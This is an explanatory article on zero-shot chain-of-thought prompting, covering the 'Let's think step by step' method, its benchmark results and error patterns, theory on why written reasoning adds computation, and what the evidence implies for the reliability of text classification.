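# Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting: how it works, when it helps and how it affects the reliability of classification

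## Background: prompting, written reasoning and what makes a classifier reliable

Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out reasoning before it answers a question, without showing it any worked examples. The best-known version comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which added "Let's think step by step" to each question and reported sharply higher scores on several kinds of reasoning problem. People now use similar instructions for many other tasks, including sorting text into categories, such as whether a post is hateful or whether a review is positive. An instruction that helps with arithmetic may not make these labels more reliable, and testing whether it does requires some terminology.

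### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this to social scientists as a very large logistic regression:

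P(next token = tᵢ | text so far) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is a list of features that the model computes from the text so far, and wᵢ is a list of learned weights for the token tᵢ. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens.

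Chain-of-thought prompting relies on the fact that a language model predicts each token from the text before it. Suppose a model has to label a post as hateful or benign. If it first writes two sentences about whom the post attacks, it uses those sentences when it computes the probability of "hateful". If it writes the label first, the sentences that follow can't affect that label.

The decoding method is the rule for picking each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every token's raw score (wᵢ · h above) by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose "benign" has a probability of 60% and "hateful" 40% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes about 69 to 31, and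 at 2 it becomes about 55 to 45. By convention, a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which would always pick "benign" here.

Sampling is used because methods that maximise probability often produce bland or repetitive prose, as *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports. Such prose is hardly a concern when the output is a one-word label. But a chain of thought can run to hundreds of tokens, so a sampled run has hundreds of chances to diverge and perhaps end at a different label. Kojima and colleagues avoided this problem by decoding greedily throughout. Even greedy decoding may not make a run exactly repeatable today. Fang and colleagues warn that factors such as server scheduling can leave a little randomness even with a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed.

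### Prompts with and without examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the terms zero-shot and few-shot their present meaning. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples ("Translate English to French", then the word to translate). A few-shot prompt adds some solved examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. The model's weights don't change in either case; the examples are part of the text that the model continues. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

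A zero-shot prompt can be long. Fang and colleagues work through a task in which a model scores how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 to 2, and their instruction defines each score at some length. The instruction would still count as zero-shot because a definition is not a solved example.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that the examples in a prompt often teach the model nothing new, and mainly indicate which of its existing skills to apply. The paper tested French-to-English translation on two GPT-3 models. On the larger one, a bare prompt with the two language names and colons scored 33.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, while a ten-example prompt in the original GPT-3 style scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example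 as part of a continuing story. This is one task on old models, but it gave people a reason to take zero-shot prompts seriously.

Chain-of-thought prompting is usually compared with direct answering, where the prompt asks for the answer at once. Leaving out the reasoning instruction is not enough to get a direct answer. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) point out in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that systems like ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. So for direct answering, they instructed the model to answer immediately and checked where in the output the answer appeared.

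That default comes from training. The original GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models, which include nearly all chat models, are further trained to follow instructions, and this improves their zero-shot performance. Reasoning models are trained to produce extended reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Because a reasoning model reasons either way, testing it with and without "Let's think step by step" compares two prompts rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

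### From scratchpads to a single instruction

The idea that a model should show its working predates zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from 2022. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out that one pass through the network takes a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer at once uses the same amount of computation on a hard sum as on an easy one. They had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then the total, 86.

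They trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily with size. On evaluating polynomials, the scratchpad raised the accuracy of a 137-billion-parameter model given four examples in its prompt from 8.8% to 20.1%, and that of a smaller model trained on the task from 31.8% to 50.7%. The scratchpad did not always help. A model trained on only 374 programming tasks predicted programs' outputs correctly 5% of the time when it traced them line by line and 10% of the time when it answered directly.

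Most of those results needed extra training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect from the prompt alone by adding reasoning steps to the answers in an ordinary few-shot prompt. For a question about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the ordinary prompt gives only "The answer is 11." Their version first says that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 plus 6 is 11. After eight such examples, the model writes out steps for the next question too. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more, and they were tiny or negative on problems that took a single step. The second finding is relevant to classification, where it's often unclear what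 the steps would be.

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting requires someone to write the reasoning for every example, and accuracy can be sensitive to small changes in the examples. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment classification test, from 54.3% to 93.4%, though their own arithmetic prompts were much less sensitive to order. Zero-shot prompts avoid the ordering problem because they contain no examples.

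Reynolds and McDonell had come close to such a prompt in early 2021. They proposed following a question with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", and showed it on a couple of problems. One asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x·x. The model wrote out some steps but answered 27 instead of 81. They didn't test the phrase across a set of questions, so their paper doesn't show whether it raised accuracy.

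Their explanation of why it might do so has held up better. They warned against letting the model give its verdict early, because whatever follows only rationalises a choice it has already made. People still make this mistake. For example, the output format that Fang and colleagues recommend for their scoring task puts the score before the reasoning. A model that fills in the fields in that order answers directly and then explains its answer, which is not a chain of thought in the sense used by Wei or Kojima.

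### Classification and multiple choice

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) writes it as a function f: D → {1, …, n}, where D is the set of inputs and n is the number of classes. A language model becomes a classifier when the prompt names the labels and asks for one of them.

Multiple-choice questions resemble classification, but their options change from one question to the next. In CommonsenseQA, one of the tests that Kojima and colleagues used, one item asks where a toy car is likely to be and another asks what getting in shape requires. Each has its own five options, so the letter B means "boy's bedroom" in the first and "exercise" in the second. A classifier has to apply the same distinction between "hateful" and "benign" thousands of times, usually following written guidelines. It can also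 assign one class too often across a whole dataset, which would distort any count or trend based on the labels.

Some tasks fall in between. A set of yes-or-no puzzles, for example, has two fixed labels, so it fits Opitz's definition, but "yes" doesn't describe a kind of puzzle the way "hateful" describes a kind of post.

The difference matters because much of the evidence on chain-of-thought prompting comes from tasks unlike labelling posts. Most of the 20 datasets that Sprague and colleagues tested are multiple-choice or short-answer. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces a benchmark of five text classification datasets and compares it with existing reasoning benchmarks, which are mostly about mathematics and code. A gain on such benchmarks is at best indirect evidence about labelling posts.

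### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It can be high even when the classifier is useless. For example, if 90 of 100 posts are benign and 10 are hateful, a classifier that labels every post benign is 90% accurate but detects none of the hateful posts.

Macro-F1 exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

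F1 = 2 × correct / (times predicted + times true)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes. For "benign" that gives 2 × 90 / (100 + 90), or about 0.95. For "hateful" it gives 0 / (0 + 10), which is 0. (Precision for "hateful" is strictly 0 divided by 0; Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, count such cases as 0.) The average is about 0.47. Opitz shows that random guessing can expect at most 1/n on this measure, 0.5 with two classes, so the 90% classifier does slightly worse than a well-chosen coin.

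Compare it with a second classifier that catches 8 of the 10 hateful posts and wrongly flags 12 benign ones:

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, benign | F1, hateful | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Catches 8 hateful posts, wrongly flags 12 | 86% | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The first scores higher on accuracy, but the second scores much higher on macro-F1. A prompt that makes a model more likely to use a rare label can therefore lower accuracy while raising macro-F1.

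Macro-F1 can also be misleading. Opitz and Burst found two formulas in use under that name, which give the same score in the all-benign example but can differ by as much as 0.5. The score also depends on how common each class is. If half the posts were hateful, the second classifier's macro-F1 would rise from 0.73 to 0.83 even if its hit rates stayed the same.

### What "reliable" can mean

Calling a prompt reliable can mean several things. In most papers on prompting, it means that the prompt gives accurate answers across many tasks, not just the one it was first tried on.

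Reliability also depends on whether a classifier gives the same label each time it is run on the same input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, deliberately separate this consistency from accuracy. They write about agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies much the same scheme to classifiers. Their measure of consistency over repeated runs is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. The classifier that calls everything benign is therefore perfectly consistent by this measure.

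Rewording a prompt can also change the labels, even when its meaning stays the same. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), 20 prompts with the same meaning produced substantially different labels on TREC, a dataset of questions classified by the type of answer they call for. Some low-accuracy prompts agreed with other prompts up to 71% of the time, so agreement between prompts is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Label changes can also reflect ambiguity in the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which used 64 prompts for each text, the texts whose labels changed were often ones that human annotators had also found ambiguous, though this varied by model.

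Changing the model is a harder test of reliability than rerunning the same one. *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) compared five models labelling song lyrics and found weaker agreement between models than between repeated runs of a single model. A researcher who checks only repeated runs would therefore overestimate how reliable the labels are. The output format can also affect results when the model and question stay fixed, if only because "two" and "this conversation scores a 2" need a rule to convert them to the same number.

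A classifier that is wrong one time in ten is far more useful if it can flag doubtful cases. Calibration measures whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy, for example whether labels given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination may matter more to someone who wants to send only the doubtful posts to a human moderator, and a model can discriminate well even if every confidence figure it gives is ten points too high.

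## The 2022 method: one prompt for the reasoning, another for the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a scoring program has to find the answer within the text. If every example in a few-shot prompt ends with "The answer is" and a number, the model usually ends its own text the same way, which makes the answer easy to find. A zero-shot prompt has no examples to copy, so Kojima and colleagues ran the model twice on each question, first for the reasoning and then for the answer. They called the method zero-shot chain of thought (zero-shot CoT).

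### The two stages

The first prompt puts the question x into a fixed template and adds a trigger phrase t, the words that elicit the reasoning. With the usual trigger phrase it looks like "Q: [x]. A: Let's think step by step." The model continues from there and produces some reasoning, z. The second prompt repeats all of this text and adds an answer phrase, a. Using + for joining pieces of text, the procedure is:

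x′ = "Q: " + x + " A: " + t

z = model(x′)

y = model(x′ + z + a)

The answer phrase depends on the kind of answer wanted. For arithmetic it is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and for a question with five options it is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". A parsing rule then takes the first number or option letter, depending on the format, from the text the model generates after this phrase. If the model writes "probably 375 and 376", the program records 375.

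In one example from Kojima and colleagues, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the question is how many blue golf balls there are. The direct-answer prompt adds "The answer (arabic numerals) is" immediately after the question, and the model writes 8. That is the number of golf balls of any colour, and the correct answer is 4.

With the trigger phrase, the model first writes that there are 16 balls, that half of them, 8, are golf balls, and that half of those, 4, are blue. The paper prints only this first stage for the juggler question, but the template determines the rest. The second prompt would contain the question, the trigger phrase, the model's reasoning, and then "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model then hardly has to calculate anything, because it can repeat the 4 from the previous line, and the parsing rule extracts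 that number.

The second prompt also produces an answer when the reasoning is cut off. Kojima and colleagues capped each output at 128 tokens for most models. On a question about boxes of candy, the model had worked out that 8 + 20 = 28 before the cap cut it off mid-sentence, and the second prompt still produced 28. On another, about selling six chocolate bars at $3 each, the model was still setting up algebra when it reached the cap and hadn't done the multiplication. The second prompt then produced $12 instead of $18. Someone who saw only the recorded answers couldn't tell that the cap had caused the mistake.

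### Results on twelve datasets

The study covered 17 models, from 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters, and 12 datasets of 254 to 2,290 questions each. Six datasets contain arithmetic problems, two test common sense, two test symbol manipulation and two test other kinds of logic. Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model that the researchers used through OpenAI's API in the spring of 2022. The table gives this model's accuracy on ten of the datasets. The other two ask yes-or-no questions, and their scores depend so heavily on the answer phrase that they need separate treatment.

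| Dataset | What a question asks for | Direct answering | Zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | Harder school word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| AQUA-RAT | Algebra, five options | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| SVAMP | Varied word problems | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| SingleEq | Easier word problems | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| AddSub | Addition and subtraction | 72.2% | 69.6% |
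| Last letters | Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Date Understanding | Working out a date | 49.3% | 67.5% |
| Shuffled Objects | Who holds what after several swaps | 31.3% | 52.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, five options | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The large gains are on tasks where direct answering did badly. Direct answering was little or no better than guessing on AQUA-RAT and Shuffled Objects, where guessing would score 20% on the first and about 33% on the second. On last letters, it got one question in 500 right. Most SingleEq and AddSub problems need no chain of calculations, and Kojima and colleagues had expected little change there.

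"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" gives no error bars, on the grounds that greedy decoding leaves no randomness. Rerunning the same questions should therefore give the same score, but a different set of questions would have given a different one. AddSub has 395 questions, so a score of around 70% is uncertain by four or five percentage points either way. The fall of 2.6 points amounts to about ten questions and could easily be chance. The fall on CommonsenseQA is about 51 questions out of 1,221 and is harder to dismiss. The rise of 61 points on MultiArith is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

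The same caution applies to the small gains. Kojima and colleagues counted a 3.3-point gain on SVAMP as a substantial improvement but a 3.4-point gain on SingleEq as roughly a tie. A second run with a plainer answer phrase fit that distinction better, since scores rose 5 points on SVAMP and not at all on SingleEq. But Google's PaLM model scored 63.1% on SVAMP with or without the trigger phrase.

PaLM did repeat the main results, going from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. For GSM8K, the paper also breaks down what happened to individual questions:

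| PaLM on GSM8K | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right both ways | 7.7% |
| Right only with zero-shot CoT | 35.3% |
| Right only with direct answering | 4.8% |
| Wrong both ways | 52.1% |

With the reasoning prompt, PaLM got more than a third of the questions it could already answer directly wrong (4.8 out of 12.5). Some of these failures were technical, with the trigger phrase making PaLM output only line breaks. Others were reasoning errors. One question asks how fast a hiker has to walk the last 6 miles of a 12-mile trail to average 4 miles an hour, after taking two hours over the first 6. PaLM correctly answered 6 when asked directly. When it reasoned, it divided the remaining 6 miles by 4 to get an hour and a half, then concluded that the hiker should walk at 4 miles an hour. On GSM8K, the reasoning prompt corrected far more answers than it spoiled. On a task where direct answers are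 already mostly right, as they often are when sorting text into categories, it could spoil many more.

The biggest gains in the table may also be specific to the models of that time. *QuantumBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems from quantum science, tested zero-shot CoT on ten newer non-reasoning models. Accuracy rose for many of them, but generally not by much.

### How the reasoning went wrong

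Kojima and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers by text-davinci-002 on MultiArith. The reasoning was sound in 94% of the right answers. They found two patterns in the wrong answers.

Sometimes the model reached the right answer, then took one unnecessary step that made it wrong. In one problem, 15 people, 8 of them children, go to a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free. The model correctly calculated that meals for the 7 adults cost $35, but then added the 8 children to the $35 and answered 43. Errors of this kind accounted for 10% of the wrong answers.

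In other cases, the model wrote something that looked like a chain of thought but contained no calculation. In one problem, a queue has 12 people in it, 10 leave and 15 join. The model repeated these facts one by one and concluded that 15 people were in line, when the answer is 17.

These two habits account for a minority of the failures. More complicated logical mistakes were the largest group, at 40% of the wrong answers.

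The errors on CommonsenseQA were different, and closer to what might go wrong when a model labels text. Kojima and colleagues again read 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and they attributed 62% of the wrong ones to mistakes of common sense and 28% to mistakes of logic. In the question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that a toy car would be in a child's room and that a child's room would be in a house, so it chose "house". Each step is reasonable, but the expected answer was "child's room", which the model had given when it answered directly.

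The model also sometimes failed to choose a single option. When asked what getting in shape requires, it listed a few healthy habits and then answered "B, C, and D". The parsing rule took the first letter, B, which happened to be correct. On a question about what would satisfy someone's curiosity, it gave a reason for each of the five options and answered "A, B, C, D, or E", which the program marked as correct because the answer was A. Kojima and colleagues judged the reasoning wrong in 22% of the correct answers they read, mainly because the model had not chosen one option. If a correct answer has to be a single choice, the true accuracy on CommonsenseQA was therefore probably somewhat below the reported 64.6%.

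*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* suggests that the prompt does improve commonsense reasoning in a way that accuracy fails to capture, because the reasoning was often sensible even when the answer was wrong. That may be so, but it's not much use to someone who needs the right answer, such as a moderator who has to remove hateful posts.

### Comparison with worked examples

Zero-shot CoT did not beat few-shot CoT, the earlier version with worked examples. The comparison used text-davinci-002 and the eight examples that Wei and colleagues had written.

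| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Direct answering, eight examples | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Few-shot CoT, two examples | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| Few-shot CoT, eight examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| Few-shot CoT, eight examples, each with the trigger phrase | 92.8% | 51.5% |

One sentence asking for reasoning helped far more than examples that gave only the answers. Examples that included reasoning helped even more, but on GSM8K two of them raised accuracy only 0.6 points above what that sentence achieved, or about eight questions.

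In the error analysis on MultiArith, few-shot CoT got only 42 of the 600 questions wrong, against about 128 for zero-shot CoT, and just one of the 42 involved a single unnecessary step. The examples all stop once they have the answer, and the model apparently learned from them to do the same. The examples did not improve its arithmetic, since both methods made about ten calculation errors (26% of the few-shot errors and 8% of the zero-shot errors).

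This help depends on how well the examples match the task. When Kojima and colleagues gave the model reasoning examples from CommonsenseQA and asked it MultiArith questions, accuracy fell to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for matching examples in the same test (93.0% in the paper's main comparison). In one question, a group earns a point for every 4 pounds of paper it recycles and has recycled 14 pounds plus another 2 pounds. The model replied in one sentence that the group had earned 3 points, when the answer is 4. The CommonsenseQA examples each contain a couple of short sentences and no arithmetic, and the model seems to have imitated that.

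On AQUA-RAT, the same commonsense examples lowered accuracy much less, from 39.0% with matching examples to 31.9%. Zero-shot CoT scored 33.5%. Both AQUA-RAT and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice, and Kojima and colleagues concluded that the model was using the examples largely to learn the answer format. A zero-shot prompt has no examples that could mismatch the task, which was perhaps the best practical argument for the method in 2022 for someone with a new task and no time to write good examples.

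Few-shot CoT no longer outperforms zero-shot CoT on mathematics, at least with stronger models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its zero-shot prompt combined the two stages of the 2022 method in one instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. With recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, adding eight examples usually made no difference or lowered accuracy. Part of the apparent advantage of examples had come from scoring software that misread the boxed answers.

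Cheng and colleagues also replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", and the largest Qwen2.5 model did about as well as before. It seems not to have used the examples, whereas text-davinci-002 had copied even unsuitable ones. Examples still helped older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B, a good deal. Cheng and colleagues suspect that newer models have already been trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that a few more examples don't help.

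### An ability already in the model?

Kojima and colleagues concluded that large language models are "decent zero-shot reasoners", and that people had underestimated them by testing them with the wrong prompts. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic, dates or the spelling of names, and the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If the model can solve a problem only with the phrase, it must already have had what it needed to solve it. Extra words alone don't produce the improvement, since in a test of 16 phrases on MultiArith, irrelevant ones such as "It's a beautiful day" didn't help.

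"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" claims that the phrase "Let's think step by step" brings out a general capacity for multi-step reasoning that doesn't depend on the task. This is hard to establish because it depends on what the models had learned from, and the paper acknowledges as a limitation that the details of the training data were not public. If the data included thousands of worked solutions to school problems, the phrase might mainly prompt the model to imitate those.

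Kojima and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that the models were relying on memory alone. Accuracy rose on arithmetic and on other tasks, and it rose in all the recent large models they tried. This is good evidence against memorised answers, which a model could have produced without any reasoning. It is weaker evidence against memorised solutions, which a model can reproduce only if the prompt lets it write out the steps. The last-letter task is more convincing because they generated its 500 questions from randomly chosen names. The model's training data probably included few of these questions, yet accuracy rose from almost zero to 57.6%.

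They also argued that OpenAI's published description of the InstructGPT training data showed no special preparation for multi-step reasoning. That description covers only part of text-davinci-002's training. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI built the model on code-davinci-002, whose training data included billions of lines of program code, and then fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on outputs that people had given the top rating. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023) reports the same origin. Programs break a task into explicit steps, so training on code is a plausible source of the model's step-by-step reasoning. Fu and Khot speculated in 2022 that it was at least partly responsible for the better chain-of-thought reasoning of this generation of models,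 according to Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025).

Training on code is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The older text-davinci-001 descends from the original GPT-3 rather than the code model, yet zero-shot CoT raised its accuracy on MultiArith from 8.0% to 47.8%. But text-davinci-002 reached 78.7%, and Kojima and colleagues had no way to tell how much of the difference came from code, better demonstrations or something else OpenAI had not disclosed. To separate these causes, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different data.

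The study is even less informative about classification. None of the ten datasets in the results table has a fixed set of labels, and the only measure is accuracy over a single run, so the study doesn't assess performance on rare classes, consistency or calibration. Nine of the ten datasets mostly involve working something out from facts given in the question. The exception, CommonsenseQA, asks which of several plausible options fits best, and zero-shot CoT reduced accuracy the most on that dataset.

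## What the written steps do, and which tasks gain from them

In the 2022 tests, the same trigger phrase greatly improved accuracy on multi-step arithmetic but lowered it on questions of everyday knowledge. Later work mostly attributes the difference to whether a question has intermediate results worth writing down.

### How writing adds computation

The scratchpad researchers had already noted that a model can use only a fixed number of layers in each pass. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, each layer processes every position in the text at once, so one pass can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

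In the Shuffled Objects puzzles from the 2022 study, people swap items several times. Who holds the red ball after the fifth swap depends on who held it after the fourth, and so on back to the start. A model that answers immediately has to work out all the swaps in one pass through its layers. If it first writes "after the first swap, Alice has the red ball", it can use that sentence as input and work out one swap at a time. The model runs through all its layers again for each token, so writing more text allows more sequential computation.

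Theorists have made this idea precise. An early example is *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), which compared what transformers can express when they answer directly with what they can express when they write out a solution. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much each amount of writing adds. For an input of n tokens, they let a transformer write t(n) tokens before its answer, and proved that

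TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ T̃IME(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. CoT(t(n)) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens first. The left half means each written token can do the work of one step of the machine. The right half limits how much more the tokens can do. The tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors.

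| Tokens written before the answer | What some transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as a long series of swaps |
| About n² | Whether a route connects two points in a network |
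| Any polynomial in n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a few words of reasoning about a very long input may add little. The claim that direct answering can't solve the problems further down the table rests on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory.

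*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates (AND, OR and NOT) can, provided the transformer writes T tokens first. Roughly, it writes the output of one gate at a time and looks up the earlier outputs that later gates use. Without written steps, a transformer that stores numbers to a fixed precision can't determine for strings of every length whether they have more ones than zeros.

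They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel and doesn't need written steps. The others were combining permutations (the swapping puzzle in mathematical form), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating circuits. On these three, models that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers, while models that answered directly needed a very large number or failed.

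The theory hasn't changed much since. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, places essentially all known results on direct answering within the same fixed-depth class. A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its chain of thought has no length limit.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that "Let's think step by step" gets a model to use them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also rely on an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. Petty (2026) makes a similar point about context-free languages, which model the nested structure of programming languages and ordinary sentences. In theory, a transformer can recognise these languages if its chain of thought is long enough, but only experiments can show whether current models do.

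The theorems are also about inputs that grow without limit. A large model may have enough layers to follow five swaps in one pass, and a school word problem is short, so we can't use the theory to determine whether a particular question needs written steps. The theory does suggest that written steps will help on tasks with long sequences of dependent steps. Deciding whether a post is hateful doesn't seem to involve such a sequence.

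### A survey of 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues checked where the gains occur. They started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 110 that compared CoT with direct answering. These papers contain 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues used the best CoT prompt and the best direct-answer prompt. They excluded methods that need several runs or external tools.

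The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (those a program could solve by manipulating symbols), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, including text classification, the average score was 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues don't count that difference as a success for CoT, because CoT uses more computation. A fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of computation, for example by combining answers to several prompts.

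Some of the large gains outside mathematics and logic came from tasks that still involve calculation. For example, one set of navigation questions can be answered by counting steps. The moral scenarios in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, require a model to judge two cases and combine the verdicts. There were a few real exceptions, such as CommitmentBank, which tests whether a model can tell if a writer is committed to the truth of a clause.

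The survey relies on published papers, and researchers who propose a reasoning method have an incentive to report tasks on which it works, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high. Even with this probable bias, the difference outside mathematics and logic is tiny.

### Fourteen models on twenty datasets

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these date from 2023 or 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The averages for the zero-shot prompts were:

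| Type of question | Direct answering | Zero-shot CoT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" here means questions that depend on common sense and natural language but need more than a simple inference, such as those in murder mysteries and law-school admission tests.

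Some gains were much larger than the averages. On GSM8K, CoT raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 18.5% to 85.4% and GPT-4o's from 58.8% to 95.8%. On CommonsenseQA, where Kojima and colleagues had seen a loss, accuracy fell for nine models, rose for four and stayed the same for one. Llama 3.1 8B fell the most, from 74.9% to 68.5%. Much of that drop may be unrelated to reasoning, because the scoring program couldn't find an answer in 8.6% of the model's CoT responses, compared with 1.1% of its direct ones.

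Sprague and colleagues tested whether the smaller gains, on the 13 datasets in the knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense groups, were more than chance. With 14 models, this took 182 comparisons, and several would look significant by luck alone at the usual 5% threshold. They therefore divided the threshold by 182, to about 0.00027. Gains in 59 comparisons (32%) met this stricter threshold, 26 of them on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

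StrategyQA and MuSR were the main exceptions outside MMLU. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that are designed to break down into smaller ones. Ten of the 14 models gained significantly on StrategyQA, and six did on MuSR. MuSR includes murder mysteries in which the culprit must have a motive, a means and an opportunity. GPT-4o's accuracy on the mysteries rose from 70.8% to 87.6%. Solving them involves something close to a calculation, because a model can check each suspect against each condition and write down the results.

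Results were much less consistent on another part of MuSR, which asks for the best way to allocate people to a team. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 63.2% to 80.4%, while Qwen 2 72B's fell from 66.8% to 58.0%.

### The equals sign

MMLU mixes mathematics with subjects such as law and medicine, so its overall gain doesn't show which questions benefited. Sprague and colleagues tried to predict this for each question by training a simple classifier on the words in the question and the model's response. They found that just checking that text for "=" worked as well as the whole classifier.

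For GPT-4o, CoT raised accuracy on MMLU by 4.2 points. Only about 10% of the questions had an equals sign in the question or the response, but they contributed 2.4 of those points. This works out to a gain of about 23 points on these questions and 2 points on the rest.

Such questions account for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU, the paper's headline figure, but the share varied widely between models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, around 60% for a typical model and only 9.8% for Llama 2 7B. The pattern is much stronger on MMLU Pro, where about 40% of the questions involve an equals sign. The share there was above 80% for 12 of the 14 models, and almost 97% for GPT-4o.

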